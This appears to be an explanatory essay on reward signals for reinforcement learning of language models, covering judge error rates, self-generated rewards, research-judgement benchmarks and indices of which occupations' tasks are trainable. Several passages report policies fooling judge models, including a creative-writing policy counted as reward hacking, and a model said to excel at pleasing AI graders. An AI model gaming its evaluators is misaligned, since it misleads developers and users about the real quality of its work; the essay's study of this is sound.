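Mathematics has answer keys, so researchers can use it to measure how often judges err. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Youden's index, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rules. If the errors were random, training against this judge would take nearly twice as long as training against the rules.

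A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. One checker, working without a reference answer, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weaker model and 83% from a stronger one, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If both of its worst rates applied at once, J would be 1 − 0.83 − 0.49 = −0.32, and training would make right answers rarer. A judge may therefore get worse as the policy gets stronger during training, but these measurements compared separate models rather than one model over the course of training.

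Judging whether an answer meets a rubric is no more reliable. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges were between 56% and 85% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

One remedy is a panel, such as Karpathy's council of judges for writing. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time. But one study found that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

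A policy can also learn to fool a judge, and larger judges are not reliably harder to fool. This makes results on writing hard to interpret. One policy, trained against a judge that reasons before its verdict, won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Gupta and Joshi count this as reward hacking because the policy had also fooled the second judge, which awarded those wins.

It is unclear how accurate a judge has to be. In one study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the policy worse, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But in another, a judge that worked through a checklist scored lower on an accuracy test than specialised reward models, yet trained better policies.

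### Comparing with a reference answer

If someone has written a good answer, a judge can rate how well an attempt matches it, as in the third row of the HealthBench table. Other methods do without the judge. The policy reasons about the question, and the software then measures how likely it is to write the reference answer next. With x for the question, z for the reasoning and y* for the reference answer, the reward is

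R = π(y* | x, z)

If the policy has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer word for word after its reasoning, the reward is 0.3. Sampling many answers after the same reasoning, and giving 1 for each exact match and 0 otherwise, would produce the same average reward, but individual rewards would vary more.

This probability is a product over tokens, so one unexpected word can reduce it to nearly zero. For a reference answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35. If one token drops to 0.01 because the policy would have used a synonym, the product falls to 0.004. A method called RLPR uses the average of the token probabilities instead, which falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. This reduces the penalty for synonyms, but the average falls just as little when the unlikely token is the one that matters, such as when the reference answer says that boric acid dissolves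 better in ethanol and the policy's reasoning points to benzene.

On general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one. Rewards of this kind give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. They also suit tasks with one good answer better than tasks like writing a short story, which can be excellent without resembling the reference story.

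### The model's own majority vote

A policy can also supply its own answer key. It attempts a question many times, the software treats the most common final answer as correct, and every attempt that gives this answer earns a reward of 1. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5% to 71.1%. Training with the true answers raised it to 71.7%.

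Many of the rewards can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. At the start of one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the most common answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 77, and ten attempts give 75 twice and eight other answers once each, including 77. The software wrongly rewards the two attempts that gave 75 and wrongly gives 0 to the one that gave 77. It correctly gives 0 to the other seven, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

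The update still pushes the policy towards 75 and away from 77. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, every correct attempt scores 0 and some wrong attempts score 1, so J is negative for that question. The method can help only if the policy learns more from the questions where its majority answer is correct.

Training a model on rewards it generates itself often works on small sets of questions. Rewarding answers that matched the model's majority vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although the model may have seen those problems before. On large training sets, every self-generated reward in one study eventually made training collapse, even with the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the measured reward kept rising. Average scores can hide the damage. Across three models in another study,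 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved after training and only 0.7% went the other way, yet average accuracy stayed level or rose.

A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks when trained with Lean checking the majority answer, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. In another experiment, providing true answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

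None of this works for essays, because no two essays are the same and there is no majority to find. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the shape of the reasoning. Their software sorts the steps in a response into kinds, such as planning or calculation, and links any two kinds that follow each other. The reward is

SR = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often two kinds linked to the same third kind are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links separating two kinds. A response that moves between three kinds of step in every combination has C = 1 and L = 1, so it earns the maximum of 1 whatever it concludes. One that goes through the three in a line earns 0.43.

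Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's scores on WildBench, a set of open-ended requests, by an average of 30.4% in relative terms, more than training on preference data did. It also raised the model's mathematics average to 72.2%, slightly higher than training with the true answers did. The reward contains no information about which answers are right, so training probably improved mathematics by drawing out abilities the model already had, as with random rewards. The WildBench gain is harder to interpret because a judge model scores that benchmark.

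### Outcomes that arrive late

Some questions acquire an answer key with time. Nobody can mark a forecast that a bill has a 70% chance of passing until the vote takes place. The reward can then be

R = 1 − (p − o)²

where p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 70% earns 0.91 if the bill passes and 0.51 if it fails. If the true chance is q, the average reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest when p = q. The policy therefore does best by giving the true probability.

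Luck makes this reward noisy. If the true chance is 60%, a policy that outputs 60% scores better than one that outputs 70% by only 0.01 on average, while the difference typically varies by about 0.1 from question to question. Telling the two policies apart at two standard errors takes nearly 400 independent questions. Forecasts about the same election or market crash are not independent, so more of them are needed.

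The wait for results is the larger problem, since developers can't update a model thousands of times if each result takes a year to arrive. They can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training data. They also have to keep the model from looking up the results.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test judgement about research. Agents read the literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. Across six models and more than 90,000 proposals, the agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. Even a very good idea would have scored badly if nobody else had pursued it.

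*TastyBench* uses a different outcome, how quickly a paper collects citations. Leading models were bad at predicting which of two papers would collect them faster, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. Waiting for an outcome shows what happened, but the outcome may not be worth aiming for.

### Whether checkable practice carries over

These substitutes would matter much less if practice on checkable tasks also made a model better at tasks that can't be checked automatically. The most direct test is to train a model only on checkable tasks and measure how its performance on other tasks changes. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model only on mathematics, and on other subjects one model often improved while the other got worse.

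The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that combined automatic checks on closed problems with rubric rewards on open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. Since adding the rubrics helped, the skills learned from checkable problems must not have carried over completely to the open-ended questions.

Comparisons between finished models provide weak evidence that the two kinds of ability go together. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests how well models choose between two ways of continuing a long task. Across 11 models, those with better scores on SWE-bench Verified tended to choose better, but the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. For engineering tasks alone, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.79. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench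 Verified but second on choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on choosing. Even if the correlation were strong, practice on checkable tasks might not be the cause, because better pre-training could improve both.

The evidence against full transfer comes mostly from real work. The two models that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index still fell short of its employee standard in Hong's test. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't identify the cause, but it is consistent with a model having had much more practice with automatic checks than with people.

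### Research judgement: TASTE

Research judgement is a useful test case because it includes decisions that researchers can score quickly and others they can hardly score at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

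Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. Estimated human accuracy on these pairs was 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model, scored 60%, and most others were close to chance.

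Some of Fable 5's errors came from the way the test presented the proposals. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. On same-question pairs, models put too much weight on how closely each proposal addressed the question, although their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points on average. Swapping the two proposals' order also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

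A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results are weak evidence that judgement has got worse. They do suggest that it hasn't obviously improved, despite rapid progress in other areas.

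### Research judgement: TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments for eight research problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. This can continue for up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt became the standard.

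The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

The experts were still better at some things. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the experts' submissions nor the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, so invention can't explain why either group did better.

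### How both results can hold

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but roughly matched the experts on four TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, so the fact that different models got the best scores doesn't explain the contrast. In TASTE, a model has to judge whether a project is worth doing, while in TasteVal it is given a project and decides what to try next.

TasteVal also provides feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, so a model that chooses a bad experiment soon gets the result and can try something else. These are close to the conditions Wei and Karpathy list for training. In TASTE, a model makes one choice and is not shown what results either project would have produced.

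TasteVal and TASTE also define success differently. TasteVal scores a model's predictions against the results the coding agent got when it ran the experiments, while TASTE scores them against the judgments of researchers, who often disagreed among themselves. TASTE could mark a model wrong for correctly predicting that a proposal unpopular with the researchers would succeed.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters by hiding the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had seen their scores, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would do against people working under the same conditions.

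When the models couldn't see their scores, Opus 5 was still far ahead of Opus 4.5, by a factor of about 9 compared with 8 when both could see them. This is some of the better evidence that ability carries over from clearly scored work to less clearly scored work. The evidence is limited because the hidden score still existed and the models could guess at it. In almost every attempt, they built their own tests to replace it.

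Other results show a similar division. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce model faults that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, and the agents' best methods beat the ideas of experienced researchers. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

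Nobody has yet used the kind of evidence TasteVal uses to test how well models choose between projects. Researchers would have to ask models and experts to choose between pairs of proposals, then carry out both projects in each pair and compare the results. Even then, someone would have to decide which results were more valuable.

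## Which occupations' tasks meet the conditions

The RL Feasibility Index scores 894 US occupations by how practical it would be to train a language model on their tasks with reinforcement learning. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built it from the 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each job. The index rates whether someone could build an environment with a usable reward, whereas most earlier indices measured what AI could already do or help with. This is close to the conditions that Wei and Karpathy list, but the index also counts training on human preferences and on the verdicts of judge models, so a high score doesn't always mean that a program can check the work.

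### How the index scores a task

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first classifies each task by whether it requires a physical body. The 43.9% of tasks that require one get a score of 0, including all the tasks of dishwashers and stonemasons. Gemini then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a 10 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | Only rare experts can judge it, and they disagree |
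| Simulability | The setting is already digital and cheap to copy | The task needs live markets or people with real stakes |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | Crucial information is unwritten or physical |
| Variability | Every case has the same structure | Every case is unique |
| Decision depth | One step | Dozens of decisions that depend on one another |
| Feedback | Immediate and specific to each step | Rare, late and only about the whole |
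| Tool access | Text, code or commands | A complicated graphical program with no scripting |
| Output | A finished product that anyone can inspect | No product, as when quality lies in a relationship |

If S̄ is the mean of the eight ratings, the task's score is

(S̄ − 1) / 9 × 100

so a mean of 7 gives (7 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 66.7. A task with all ones scores 0 and a task with all tens scores 100.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance, which O\*NET rates from 1 to 5. Suppose a job has only two tasks, a digital one that scores 66.7 with an importance of 4 and a physical one that scores 0 with an importance of 2. The job scores (4 × 66.7 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 44.4.

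Gemini receives the occupation along with the task, because the same words can describe very different work. For example, a legal secretary who drafts correspondence often fills in a template, while a chief executive's letter may affect the whole company.

### Which occupations score highest

Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Travel agents and tax preparers are also in the top ten. These jobs mostly involve handling digital records according to fixed rules. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office support 53.2, and business and finance 50.4. Construction averages 7.6, and 47 occupations score 0 because all their tasks are physical.

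Reinforcement learning may add little to a job with a high score. By design, the index doesn't account for rule-based software, so a task can score high even if a conventional program already does it well. The jobs at the top of this list resemble typing and bookkeeping, which Karpathy includes among his examples of work that ordinary software took over in the 1980s.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also matched the scores to about 94 million job records. The average score rises from 37.0 for entry-level positions to 42.9 in the middle of the seniority scale, then falls to 34.2 for executives. When positions are ranked by pay, the average rises from 34.2 in the lowest tenth to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, but is 39.0 in the highest. Once they account for seniority, pay has no clear relationship with the score.

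### Power plant operators and chief executives

Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on the RL Feasibility Index but low on the best-known index of exposure to language models, which Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. That index counts a task fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if the saving would require extra software. A plant operator watches instruments and adjusts controls. This work involves little text, but the choices are limited, the instruments soon show the effect of each one, and software can simulate the plant.

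Chief executives and musicians show the reverse pattern. A language model can draft a chief executive's speeches and summarise reports, but nobody can run the same merger a thousand times to find out which decisions work, and the results may take years to appear. Musicians have to perform physically, and listeners disagree about what is good.

These contrasts involve few workers. Occupations that score above the median on the RL index but not on the older one account for 3.3% of positions, and those with the reverse pattern account for 5.4%. Three quarters of positions are in occupations that score above the median on both, though the median on the RL index is only 28.9.

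The two indices have a correlation of 0.91 across all occupations, mainly because both give low scores to physical work. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink recalculated both indices using only the tasks that pass the physical filter, the correlation fell to 0.38. It fell to −0.10 when human ratings replaced GPT-4's in the older index. Of the 150 occupations that scored high on the RL index and low on the older one after the restriction to these tasks, only 17 had done so before. The power plant operators' position may therefore depend on how the comparison treats physical tasks.

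### How far to trust the scores

The ratings hardly depend on which language model produces them. Occupation scores from GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 correlate with Gemini's at 0.97. Ratings of individual tasks vary more, and any two models differ on the physical filter for about 5% to 6% of tasks, roughly 800 to 1,150. But agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, because language models often make the same mistakes. The instructions also include methods that are "plausibly achievable" within five years, so each score is partly a language model's forecast.

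Equal weighting is a more basic problem. A task rated 7 on all eight dimensions scores 66.7. A task rated 8 on six dimensions, 7 on another and 1 on verification gets the same score, although nobody can reliably tell whether an attempt at it has succeeded. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more suitable than one that is perfectly simulable but impossible to verify. This is a good argument for treating the two dimensions alike, but it also implies that either failure is enough to prevent training. They also call simulability a prerequisite, although it makes up only an eighth of the score.

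*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) describes an index that avoids this by giving each task the score of its weakest component. By that rule, the task with a 1 for verification would score 0. The choice of rule may affect the overall ranking less than this example suggests, because the eight ratings tend to rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of their variation. This may be partly because one model gives all eight ratings in the same response, so a high rating on one dimension could influence the others.

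None of the eight dimensions measures the base model's coverage, and the rater is only instructed to assume a highly capable pre-trained model. The index also gives 0 to all physical work because it isn't digital, although the humanoid robot that learned to pick up a bowl in simulation shows that some physical tasks can meet the conditions. A stonemason's 0 therefore doesn't measure whether a robot could learn the work.

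In the latest abstract and introduction, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink do not claim to have validated their scores against actual deployments of AI. They list comparisons with expert ratings and observed automation as next steps. In an earlier version, they reported that job openings had recently fallen in high-scoring occupations relative to others. But they looked for changes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly two years before o1 brought RLVR to wide attention. Since the scores closely track exposure to language models in general, the decline would be weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

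### An index based on Moravec's paradox

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) starts instead from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. One explanation is that evolution had a very long time to refine movement and perception, so people differ little in those skills but a great deal in mathematics, which is recent. A large gap between the best and the average professional may therefore be a sign that machines can overtake both.

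Schaal had three language models score about 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 the most automatable:

- how much trained workers differ in performance
- how much digital data exists about the task
- how little unwritten knowledge it takes
- how little it relies on things the human brain does efficiently, such as handling objects or reading a social situation.

The score is the average of the four. Management, STEM and science occupations come out highest, while maintenance, agriculture and construction come out lowest.

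The two indices agree about construction but differ on senior managers. Schaal's example of developing trading strategies helps explain why. The task gets Schaal's top score for differences in performance because the best traders do far better than average ones, but on the RL index, needing a live market is a reason for the lowest simulability rating. Schaal's factors don't include whether anyone can check the result or repeat the attempt, so a job can score high even if trial and error would be impractical. That isn't necessarily a fault, since AI can also learn from existing text and recordings.

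Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with that of Eloundou and colleagues. Two quite different sets of instructions therefore led language models to similar rankings, but this doesn't show that either ranking is correct. Some results look like errors. For example, pharmacy technicians are among the five most exposed occupations, apparently because one of the three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title. That model also returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks.

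### When doing the work produces the data

Both indices give each task a fixed score. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, by contrast, a task becomes easier to automate as data about it accumulates. Their economic model assumes that people and machines can each do any task, and that whichever is cheaper does it. If w is the wage, r the cost of running a machine for the same time, and ψ the amount each produces in that time, the machine takes over when

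r / ψ(machine) < w / ψ(worker)

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 10 insurance claims an hour, or $3 per claim. A machine that costs $2 an hour but takes two hours per claim costs $4 per claim, so the clerk keeps the work. If more data doubles the machine's speed, its cost falls to $2 per claim and the employer switches. Each claim the machine processes then adds data that makes it even faster.

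How many tasks machines eventually take over depends on σ, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task's output for another's, and η, which measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. If σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks. If σ is larger, production can concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, leaving others to people indefinitely. When η = 0.5, the threshold is σ = 2. This limit can disappear if data from one task also helps with related tasks, provided a chain of such links connects every task to every other.

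Even then, the last tasks take a long time to automate. Without growth in the stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it fell as 1/t, for example, it would reach 10% in year 10 but 1% only in year 100. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply.

The theory from Farboodi and colleagues treats data as a by-product of ordinary work, and it doesn't provide estimates for real occupations. But RLVR can produce its own data, as R1-Zero did with 5.3 million attempts at problems nobody needed solved. The theory's feedback loop should therefore matter most for work that developers can't simulate, where they need recordings of people or machines doing the real job. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that verifiability also matters in the theory, because tasks with clear and frequent rewards produce more useful training data.

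### From learnable tasks to automated jobs

Common tasks are much more attractive than rare ones with the same feasibility score, because the upfront cost of building the environments and training the model is spread over more workers. Suppose that cost is $2 million, and the model saves a tenth of each worker's $50,000 salary. If every employer in an occupation with 100,000 workers used the model, they would save $500 million a year and cover the upfront cost in less than two days. In an occupation with 100 workers, covering it would take four years, even before counting the cost of running the model.

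Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that some of the highest-scoring occupations are poorly paid, which weakens the case for investment. Research co-authored by the economist Daron Acemoglu, described in the MIT Economics article *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, found that automation often reduced the earnings of workers without degrees who had been paid more than others with similar qualifications. If AI follows the same pattern, the pay of the people who do a task may be a better predictor of whether it is automated than the task's score.

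Most jobs also include tasks that AI can't take over. *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) scored 18,156 tasks for their suitability for machine learning. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few could be fully automated, and employers usually had to redesign jobs to benefit.

The order of the tasks also matters, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues. If AI can do the first three steps of a six-step job, the work passes from AI to a person once. If AI can instead do the first, third and fifth steps, the work changes hands five times, and someone may have to check or explain it each time. An average over tasks gives both jobs the same score.

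The tasks that remain after automation affect the people who do the job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes research by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries to compare automation that raises the expertise a job requires with automation that lowers it. Only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted stagnant wages and job losses, although 39 countries is a small sample.

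Liability can keep a person in charge of a task that a model has learned. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* treats severe risk as a veto. Suppose running a reactor has two parts. Reading the instruments is 90% automatable, and deciding whether to shut down is 10% automatable because a mistake could be catastrophic. The average is 50%, but the veto lowers the score for the whole task to 10%. Nuclear reactor operators are among the occupations that score high on the RL Feasibility Index and low on the older index, so some of the tasks that reinforcement learning newly exposes may be among the last that people hand over to a model.

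Finally, cheaper work can increase demand. If AI halves the labour needed for each unit of output and customers then buy more than twice as much, total hours rise. That seems unlikely for tax returns, since most people need only one a year, but more plausible for software. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink therefore don't treat their index as a forecast of employment.

### An earlier forecast, checked

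In 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations and put about 47% of US jobs at high risk. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared those estimates with what happened to 70 of the occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Risk in the 2017 forecast | Occupations | Average change in employment | Range |
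|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | −51% to +131% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | −45% to +29% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | −16% to +55% |

The low-risk group did best, as the forecast implied, but an occupation's risk group was a poor guide to how that occupation did. The high-risk group included both the largest fall, for telemarketers, and the largest rise, for people who work as models. Without that rise, the group's average would be about −6% instead of −3%. The 70 occupations came from lists of those most and least suited to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so they don't represent the whole economy. The pandemic also affected many of them.

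Six of these occupations are also among the 20 that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list at the top and bottom of their index.

| Occupation | RL Feasibility Index | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | 75.5 | −33% |
| Statistical assistants | 72.0 | −40% |
| Cement masons | 0 | +5% |
| Dishwashers | 0 | −8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | −8% |
| Floor sanders | 0 | −16% |

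The two high-scoring occupations shrank most, but six cases are too few to prove much, and almost all of the period came before RLVR was widely used. Older software could explain those losses, since it was also well suited to proofreading and routine statistics. Floor sanding scored 0 but still lost a sixth of its jobs, so even a large fall in employment is poor evidence that AI has learned the work.
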